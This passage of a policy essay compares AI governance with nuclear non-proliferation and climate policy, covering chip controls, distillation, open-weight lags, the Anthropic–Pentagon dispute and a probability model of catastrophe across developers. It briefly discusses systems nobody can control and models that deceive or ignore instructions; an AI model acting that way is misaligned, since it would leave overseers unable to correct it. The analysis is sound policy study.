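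Horowitz and Kahn expect the concentration to be temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to build their own supply chain. This is quite likely in the long run. Other countries also learned to build centrifuges, some of them from A. Q. Khan, but nuclear controls remained useful because building a plant took years and was hard to hide. The usefulness of chip controls depends on how many years they last and on what happens to the models in the meantime.

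### Leaks that need no chips

Soviet spies obtained secrets about the bomb from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built it. Hatz reports that Toby Ord takes this as a warning that key ideas in AI would leak even from a laboratory as tightly guarded as Los Alamos. Yet the Soviets still had to produce their own plutonium, and Libya had a warhead design for years without producing a warhead. Sastry and colleagues conclude that such knowledge is often not enough for a country to get the bomb, and see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights.

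Someone with moderate expertise who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of a training run that may have cost $100 million, without repeating any of the work. Non-proliferation would have failed if the Khan network had been able to send its customers highly enriched uranium as easily as weights can be sent over the internet.

Anyone with a copy of the weights still needs chips to run the model. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training, but running ten thousand around the clock takes a great many, so chip controls can limit the scale at which someone uses a stolen or downloaded model. This limit is also weakening. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) studied the falling price of running open-weight models and removed the part due to cheaper hardware. The remaining efficiency gain was around threefold a year, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports.

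A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This may require little more than a paid account and a very large number of questions. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

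Nobody has established how much training on the answers of American models has helped Chinese developers. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese developers are getting a large part of the benefit of an American training run from the answers that American companies sell. A nuclear power company does not have this problem, because its customers cannot rebuild the reactor from the electricity they buy. American developers can look for suspicious accounts and block them, but they cannot entirely prevent the practice as long as they sell access widely.

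### The case for checking the hardware

Baker is more hopeful than most critics of the nuclear comparison, at least about training runs that need thousands of specialised chips. He imagines chips with built-in mechanisms that help show whether their owner has kept to a treaty. Inspectors would check that the mechanisms were present and that nobody had tampered with them. One of his sample rules would stop the training of any large model whose hacking ability reached an agreed level.

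For each likely objection, he then looks for a nuclear case in which states overcame a problem at least as bad. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. The inspections would be expensive, but his rough calculations put their direct cost at or below what states already accept for nuclear material. There is no existing inspectorate to build on, but he points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections covered only research reactors at first, and the superpowers let inspectors see their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

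This is a good answer to people who say states would never accept such inspections. It depends on several things that did not exist when Baker wrote, above all a secure way to check a chip without revealing its owner's secrets. He also thought governments were less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. This objection is serious for Baker's rule about hacking ability, which depends on a test that everyone trusts. It is much less serious for a rule about the size of training runs, because chips and hours are physical quantities that inspectors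 can count.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5 times a year. If that continued for three years, all the chips sold before today would supply only about 6 per cent of the total. A government that required the mechanisms in new chips would therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power fairly soon, even though many ordinary chips are already in use. Old chips would still be enough for smaller runs, however, and smaller runs become more capable every year.

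### How the barrier erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. Suppose a training run costs C today and the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the run costs C divided by g to the power t. A group with a budget of B can afford it when that figure has fallen to B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years.

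A training run the size of GPT-4's would have cost roughly $100 million at the cloud prices that Sastry and colleagues used. If the initial cost C is $100 million and the cost falls by a factor g of 3 each year, a group with $1 million would have to wait about 4.2 years.

Published estimates of g vary widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a central figure of 3.22 and a range of 1.54 to 6.75. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models and finds annual reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute yet used to reach each level of capability, and its figure depends partly on subjective weights.

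| Estimate | g | Wait for the $1 million group |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.54 | 10.7 years |
| Tadepalli, central | 3.22 | 3.9 years |
| Tadepalli, high end | 6.75 | 2.4 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | 60 | 1.1 years |

These values of g reflect only better algorithms and data, so cheaper chips would shorten the wait further. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) equates Moore's law with computing becoming 32 times cheaper over ten years. If computing also became cheaper at that pace, Tadepalli's central estimate would fall from 3.9 years to about three.

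The same work also gives a reason to think that small groups might wait longer. It finds that most of the measured progress came from a few large changes in how models are built, and that these helped large runs much more than small ones. Over ten years, the gain in efficiency could be 22,000 times for a large run but only 20 times for a very small one. However, at the prices used above, $1 million buys about 20 million times as much computation as that very small run uses, so the group in the example would probably lose only part of the benefit. More importantly, g is unlikely to be constant. Costs could change little for several years and then drop suddenly, and a government relying on the average would be unprepared.

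Because the formula uses a logarithm, even a very large difference in budget produces only a modest delay. With g at 3.22, a group with a tenth of the budget waits about two more years. By the same arithmetic, an export control that made computing ten times more expensive for its targets would delay them by about two years. A legal threshold based on the amount of computation would have to fall about tenfold every two years to keep covering the same capability, and each cut would bring in companies that nobody had meant to regulate.

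Nothing like this happened to fissile material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA still sets its significant quantity at eight kilograms. Skilled designers can manage with less, but physics sets a minimum. Enrichment did become cheaper, and secret plants easier to hide, because a centrifuge plant uses roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of the older gaseous diffusion plants. But McNamara was worried about a two- to fivefold drop in the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons. At Tadepalli's central estimate, the cost of a given AI capability falls fivefold in less than a year and a half.

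### A lag of months

The group with $1 million may not have to wait, because a much richer company may train a similar model and publish the weights. How good a model the group can get then depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on 3 December 2026 by taking each model's score on a combined index and finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. If Moonshot did start releasing models a year apart, its own lag could therefore exceed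 a year before each release, though another company might well publish a better open-weight model in between.

Other measurements mostly give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average of four months between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in October for hacking ability, the risk that worries many governments most. The British government's AI institute had put that gap at four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All of these compare open models with publicly available closed ones. The leading laboratories may have stronger private models, which would make the lag behind the true frontier longer.

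Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without export controls, so these lags can't be read as the controls' effect. They do show that chip controls cannot protect a capability for four years if a company with enough chips releases it openly after four months. Governments could forbid such releases. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An American ban would not have affected the leading open-weight model, which is Chinese.

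Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, conclude in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that non-proliferation can gain a few months at most. They would use that time to build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They also warn that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could undo a policy that depends on computing power being scarce. Sastry and colleagues, who are much more favorable to chip controls, come close to this view, suggesting that such controls may determine when a capability becomes available and to whom, but not whether it does.

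A lead of a few months helps if defenders can act quickly. When a new model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer can give it first to the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and banking systems, so they can fix many of the flaws before an open-weight model finds them. The benefit is smaller for hospitals and small public bodies, which often install fixes late or run equipment that nobody maintains any more.

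Biological defences take longer. Governments could tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders within months if the law were ready, but they would need more time to build vaccine factories or improve ventilation in public buildings. Diplomacy is slower still. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate, even though both superpowers supported it, and the IAEA needed most of a decade to repair the weakness that Iraq had exposed. Governments that want to use a four-month delay therefore have to do most of the work before the delay begins.

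## State programmes and commercial developers

Whether defenders get those few months depends largely on companies, which decide when to release their models and to whom. No company had that choice with the atomic bomb, because the American government paid for the first bombs, chose who could know about them and owned the plants that made the material for them.

### A government monopoly

The Manhattan Project started in 1942 and had two working bomb designs three years later. It cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 prices, according to Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. Private companies did much of the work, but on the government's terms. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any claim to the patents. Most members of Congress did not know what the money was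 for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president.

Congress carried much of this control into peacetime. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all the fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for weapons. Information about designing bombs or producing fissile material was secret without any official having to classify it. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence because it wanted a civilian power industry, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

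The government's monopoly over nuclear technology took almost nothing away from private business, because the government had built the whole industry itself and nobody else yet had much use for plutonium. A government that wanted the same monopoly over AI would have to take over some of the world's largest companies, along with services that more than a billion people use.

### Private money

In about 2019, Martin and Halina thought that only a wealthy state, probably one at war, would spend as much on a technical project as the bomb had cost. They wrote that AI might attract a similar sum, but worldwide and over several decades. Companies reached that sum much sooner. For 2026 alone, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*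 (2026). The total is about $740 billion, though some of it has nothing to do with AI. At that rate, the four companies spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project roughly every three weeks.

Revenue is growing quickly too. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to more than $20 billion in March 2026, as Derek Thompson (2026) notes in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*.

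Martin and Halina also pointed out that the Manhattan Project could draw on half a century of nuclear physics, whereas nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. They thought this made a crash programme in AI a risky investment. Nobody understands those principles much better today, but companies invested anyway and got far more capable models.

Their remaining arguments hold up better. The bomb was a well-defined problem, and after the test in New Mexico in July 1945 everyone on the project knew they had solved it. AI has no such moment because researchers do not agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence, and a company that finishes one model starts on the next. The war also let the American government gather most of the relevant experts to work on one goal, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies.

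A government can store a nuclear weapon unused and consider the money well spent, but a company that withheld its best AI model would lose the sales that pay for the next one while still owing money for data centres. The company therefore wants many customers, and wants them soon because a competitor may release a better model within weeks.

Whether a state or a company develops a technology affects how ideas spread. The physicists at Los Alamos could not legally take their work to another employer. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies are based in California, which does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

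Companies usually know more about their models than the officials who regulate them. In June 2026 Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside an essay by Amodei on AI policy. The company is well placed to know which tests are useful, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether it has left out an inconvenient one. Public ownership had a similar weakness. The Atomic Energy Commission had the expertise to regulate reactors, but it was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and split the two tasks between separate agencies.

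Commercial developers do sometimes work with the state. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Derek Thompson that the company had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, to test what its models understood about nuclear technology. The government was the better judge of their answers because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

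### Anthropic and the Department of War

According to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) agreed in the summer of 2024 to use Anthropic's model Claude on classified systems (EconTalk, 2026). The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find and kill their targets without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract a year later and kept both limits. The expanded contract was worth up to $200 million, and three other AI companies received awards at the same time, according to Legis1's summary of a report for Congress. Even if the department had spent all of that money in one year, it would have been about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in March 2026.

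That autumn the department decided it wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, argued that the government should have the final say over how it uses the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic dropped many of its restrictions but kept these two.

Relations got worse after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael later wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives both versions.

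On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused on 26 February, in a statement that the technology newsletter Stratechery quotes in *Anthropic and Alignment*. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might be necessary one day, but he did not consider current models reliable enough for full autonomy. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

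The department had also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Amodei said the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the label and told military contractors to stop working with the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Taken literally, his order would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres it needs. The formal decision on 3 March was narrower. It barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department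 but let them use it elsewhere.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the same day as Trump's order. It said it had secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. As Ball understood it, OpenAI would rely mainly on technical safeguards, such as a model that recognises and refuses requests for mass surveillance. If so, a private company would still have some control over what the department can do, through the model's training instead of the contract.

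Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked the wider bans and one of the two labels. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

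The appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the other label, refusing to suspend it in April and upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the law covers any supplier that might alter a product to withhold a function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it cannot switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deliberate subversion. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Both rulings stand for now, and appeals could take years.

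The majority's point about new versions marks a real difference between AI and the bomb. An air force can keep a bomb for decades, whatever its manufacturer thinks about how later bombs should be used. A department that relies on an AI model needs its developer to keep improving it, and the developer's views about acceptable uses may affect every version.

Although the government was a small customer of Anthropic, it has power over the company, mostly through its control over what other businesses may do. Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is far more than its government contract was worth.

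Martin and Halina found one strong similarity between AI and the Manhattan Project: the people who build a technology often have little say in its use. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war, but the government used it anyway. Anthropic had more influence than the physicists because it owned what it had made and could refuse to sell it on the department's terms. But it could not stop the department from buying a different model.

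### Bombs and factories

The dispute started an argument about how much say a company like Anthropic should have. In January 2026 Amodei had said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asked what would follow if Amodei was right.

Ben Thompson argues that nuclear weapons matter so much because they limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has them. If AI becomes that powerful, he argues, a company that controls it is building a power base that might rival the American armed forces, and no government would tolerate this. He concludes that Anthropic can either leave the final decisions to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. He admits that current models are nowhere near that powerful, and he thought Hegseth's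 order went beyond the law. He shares the worry about surveillance but wants elected politicians to address it through new laws, because voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him.

This argument is awkward for Anthropic because it starts from Amodei's own forecast. Someone who regards AI as ordinary software can ignore it, but Anthropic talks about nuclear weapons when it wants export controls, so it cannot easily drop the comparison when the subject is its own power. When Derek Thompson put this to Clark, he replied that AI is like a factory that can produce cars, scooters and nuclear weapons at the same time. He said a company should work with the government to remove the nuclear weapons and sell the things that society has decided to allow. The analogy describes the technology reasonably well, but it doesn't settle who decides about the cases in between, such as surveillance.

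Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, replied to Ben Thompson on 11 March in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He agrees that the department was entitled to stop using Claude, and says he would probably have done the same, because an army cannot let a contractor switch off something it depends on. But he objects to the attempt to ruin the company.

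Patel thinks AI is much more like industrialisation than a bomb, since it has thousands of uses in every part of the economy. Industrialisation also led to chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually the atomic bomb. He argues that free countries banned or regulated those specific uses without giving the government control of every factory. He thinks they should treat AI the same way, by outlawing destructive uses such as cyberattacks and limiting what the government itself may do with it. He is wary of broader regulation because a future leader could stretch terms like "catastrophic risk" to cover any model that did not follow the leader's orders.

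Patel does not expect companies to prevent mass surveillance by refusing to help with it. He estimates that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras. Suppose a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, and each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the small units of data that models process. At ten cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold every year, which would reduce the annual cost to about $3 million by 2030. Even if the price fell only about threefold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, the cost would be about $370 million, which a government could easily afford. Open-weight models could do the work, so laws and public opinion would be the only obstacles.

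Patel slightly oversimplifies the history. In 1942 the American government stopped the production of civilian cars so that factories could make weapons, and the Defense Production Act still gives it some of that power. Besides banning chemical weapons, governments now send inspectors to civilian chemical plants. But these powers were temporary or fairly narrow, and none resembled the nuclear monopoly of 1946. They don't undermine Patel's main claim that free countries have not normally responded to a general-purpose technology by taking it over.

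Competition matters just as much to his case. He argues that the government did not need to force Anthropic to do anything, because it could have made a voluntary deal with one of half a dozen competitors. OpenAI's agreement and the short lag of open-weight models support this argument. He concedes that if one company gained an insurmountable lead in building robot armies and superhuman hackers, it would be unacceptable for that company to be private. He therefore differs from Ben Thompson mainly in expecting many companies to stay close to the frontier. That has been true so far, but could change if one company's AI began to speed up its research much more than its competitors' did.

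Patel's approach also has trouble with harms that a single user could cause before anyone enforced the law. For those harms, it matters who gets access to the model.

### Control without ownership

Governments can control a technology without owning it, as they did with private power companies, and owners can choose to restrict their own sales. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations. The release programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain practical gain in finding them.

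On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The company had therefore held back that level of capability for about two months, and it decided for itself both to withhold it and to release it. This is good evidence that a commercial developer will give up some sales for safety, but weak evidence that it would do so for long.

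Anthropic now sells a lasting version of the arrangement. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This is close to what Hickey suggested for biology, and it may last longer than a delay because Anthropic earns money from both versions.

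The White House has mostly asked companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 companies signed a set of these with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

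Outside auditors could reduce the companies' advantage in knowledge, although an auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. The accord itself gives the government no legal power to act on the auditors' findings, but companies that watched the Anthropic dispute may not feel entirely free to refuse a request from this White House.

State laws are binding but modest. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). They will have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and Anthropic was earning that much every half hour by March 2026. California has required published frameworks and incident reports since January 2026. Illinois will add annual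 independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

These laws give the public more information about what developers are doing, but they do not require a licence to train or release a model, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did for running a reactor. The government was in a much stronger position then, because it owned the industry it was opening up and could set conditions before any company had a reactor. With AI, legislators have to impose conditions on companies that already have customers, investors and lobbyists.

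## How the harm arises: accumulated emissions and single failures

Climate politics is difficult largely because billions of people and firms each add a little carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and the total does the harm. Some harms from AI may build up in this way, but the gravest ones, such as a catastrophe caused by a system that nobody can control, could come from a single developer. Climate change still looks like a better precedent for AI than nuclear weapons in one respect, because governments that try to limit fossil fuels also face companies with customers, investors and lobbyists.

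### The climate as a stock problem

Economists call climate change a stock problem because the damage depends on how much carbon dioxide has accumulated, and only indirectly on how much people emit this year. Warming rises almost linearly with cumulative emissions. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which by the central estimate accounts for about 1.1°C.

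Warming rises almost in proportion to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, so a tonne does about the same damage whoever emits it. A country that emits a gigatonne in a year adds roughly 0.0005°C of warming. Warming from carbon dioxide stops only when net emissions reach zero. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites calculations that about 70 per cent of the peak increase in atmospheric concentration would remain a century after all emissions stopped, and about 40 per cent after a thousand years.

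Emissions are a classic externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. Suppose that a small cut in emissions costs a country 10 cents and is worth 5 cents to each of ten countries, including itself. The ten together gain 50 cents for the 10 spent, but the country that pays is 5 cents worse off. It does better to free-ride, leaving the cutting to others. A stable climate is a public good, because one country's benefit leaves no less for the others and no country can be shut out. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that free-riding is harder to solve between countries than within one, because a national government can tax its citizens to pay for public goods but there is no world government to tax countries.

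### Whose conduct decides the outcome

Some global public goods are more prone to free-riding than others. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2010) sorts them by whose efforts determine the result. The last column of the table below gives the closest case in AI.

| Type | Who determines the result | Example | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most capable actor | Diverting an asteroid | Finding a reliable way to control advanced models |
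| Weakest link | The least careful actor | Eradicating polio | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model from thieves |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone, added together | Slowing climate change | Limiting the spread of machine-made falsehoods |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone able to act, by not acting | A ban on human reproductive cloning | Not building systems that nobody knows how to control |

Single best efforts are the easiest to supply, because one country may gain enough to pay for everything. Barrett's chapter gives the example of polio vaccines, which were worth more to the United States alone than they cost to develop. An AI company might likewise pay for a safety breakthrough because it needs one itself. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, suggests putting more money into such research and sharing the results. But such a discovery protects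 the world only if the least careful developer also uses it, so one company's best effort can still leave a weakest link elsewhere. The company may also have a commercial reason to keep the discovery secret, because methods that make a model easier to control often make it more useful.

Mutual restraint raises a different difficulty, because not everyone agrees that it is a public good. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book in *Book Review*, objects to treating a ban on therapeutic cloning as a public good, since many people have no informed opinion on it and others may want the treatments. Everyone wants to be rid of polio, but governments and companies disagree about whether the world would be better off without more capable AI. Calling restraint a public good therefore assumes the answer to part of that dispute.

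Weitzman adds a case in which the harm comes from too much action. A country could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which he estimates would cost around $8 billion a year. Even a medium-sized economy could afford this, and every other country would have to live with the effects on its weather, even if many of them did not want it. He calls such a country a free driver, in contrast to free riders, who do too little of something that helps everyone.

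A developer that trained an uncontrollable system would be a free driver in this sense. The most confident developer would set the level of risk for everybody, including people who had never used its products. Weitzman thought free driving might be easier to govern than free-riding because countries would not have to split a large bill, and he proposed requiring a supermajority of them to approve any increase in cooling. This hope applies poorly to AI, because a leading developer that agrees to hold back gives up a large part of its expected income, while a country that agrees not to spray particles gives up no existing industry.

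Misuse is mostly a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one sufficiently capable model with poor safeguards, and strict rules at other companies don't make that model less useful. Resilience can limit the damage, but it also depends on how well defenders protect their weakest systems.

Gradual harms fit the climate pattern best. If employers stop hiring junior staff because AI does the work, no single employer causes the shortage of experienced people ten years later. Similarly, no single fake video makes people distrust real ones. As with emissions, stopping any one contributor would achieve very little. The comparison is still imperfect, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, while a country that loses jobs to AI can respond with its own taxes, benefits and training, and depends much less on what other governments do. False information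 crosses borders more easily than job losses do, but it does not obviously persist for centuries, as carbon dioxide does.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose that developer i has a probability p_i of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that one developer's luck does not affect another's. The chance that none of them causes one is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

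P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

| Developers | Sum of their risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Nine at 0.1% and one at 10% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Nine at zero and one at 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten at 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Ten at 20% | 200% | 89% |

If ten developers each have a 1 per cent risk of failure, the total risk is close to the sum of their individual risks, much as warming is close to proportional to total emissions. Each developer that halves its risk lowers the total by about half a percentage point, so intuitions from climate policy work quite well here.

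Asking every developer for the same modest improvement works badly when one is far more careless than the rest. In the example of nine careful developers and one careless one, the total risk is 10.8 per cent. It would fall only to 10 per cent if the nine eliminated their risk entirely, but to 1 per cent if the tenth became as careful as the others. Blomquist and colleagues worry that describing safety as a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and states. The example supports their concern, because a campaign aimed equally at all ten developers would spend most of its effort on the nine who contribute little of the risk.

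A few large countries account for most emissions, but warming would continue even if the largest emitter stopped completely, and no country could cause a century's warming with one mistake. With AI, a single failure at one of ten developers could cause all the damage, even if the other nine behaved well.

A developer's caution achieves more when its competitors are cautious too. If ten developers each run a risk as high as 20 per cent and one of them becomes perfectly safe, the total risk of catastrophe falls only from 89 to 87 per cent, because the others would probably cause one anyway. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids emitting prevents about the same warming whatever other countries emit.

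The formula assumes that developers fail independently, which is doubtful for companies that hire one another's staff and use similar methods. If ten developers each had a 1 per cent chance of failure but shared a single flaw, so that all failed or none did, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 per cent instead of 9.6 per cent. Shared methods can thus reduce the chance that any developer fails, but if a shared flaw does cause a failure, nobody has a sound model to fall back on.

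Risk also accumulates over time. If the ten developers each ran a 1 per cent risk every year, the chance of a catastrophe within a decade would be about 63 per cent. But a year of risky training that ends well may leave nothing behind, unlike a year of emissions, which leaves gas in the air. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. The danger from training ends with the training run, while the danger from use continues every month. Published weights are probably AI's closest equivalent to carbon dioxide, because nobody can take them back.

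### By-products and products

For a power company, carbon dioxide is a by-product. If wind and batteries were as cheap and reliable as coal, the company could switch without its customers noticing. Anomaly thinks the availability of cheap substitutes partly explains why countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer but struggled to agree on limiting greenhouse gases. An AI company sells capability, and much of the danger comes from that same capability. It can power its data centres with cleaner electricity, but there is no harmless substitute for the capability its customers pay for.

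Some dangerous properties are more like pollution. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or ignores instructions, so a company has a commercial reason to remove those tendencies. It has less reason to go beyond what customers notice, because it pays for the extra work while most of the benefit goes to others. For this reason, Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety.

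Developers would also suffer in a catastrophe, and some people hope this will align developers' interests with everyone else's. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early mathematical model of an AI race, published by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, which gave every competitor a payoff of zero if disaster struck. A coal company bears only a tiny part of the damage from its emissions, whereas an AI company that caused human extinction would lose everything. But a developer also stands to gain benefits that bystanders will not share, so it may be reasonable, from its own point of view, to accept a risk that they would refuse.

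Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure how far these interests diverge. His model has three competing laboratories and covers the period from AI that automates the engineering behind machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three could commit to the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 per cent. That pace does not account for losses to anyone outside the laboratories.

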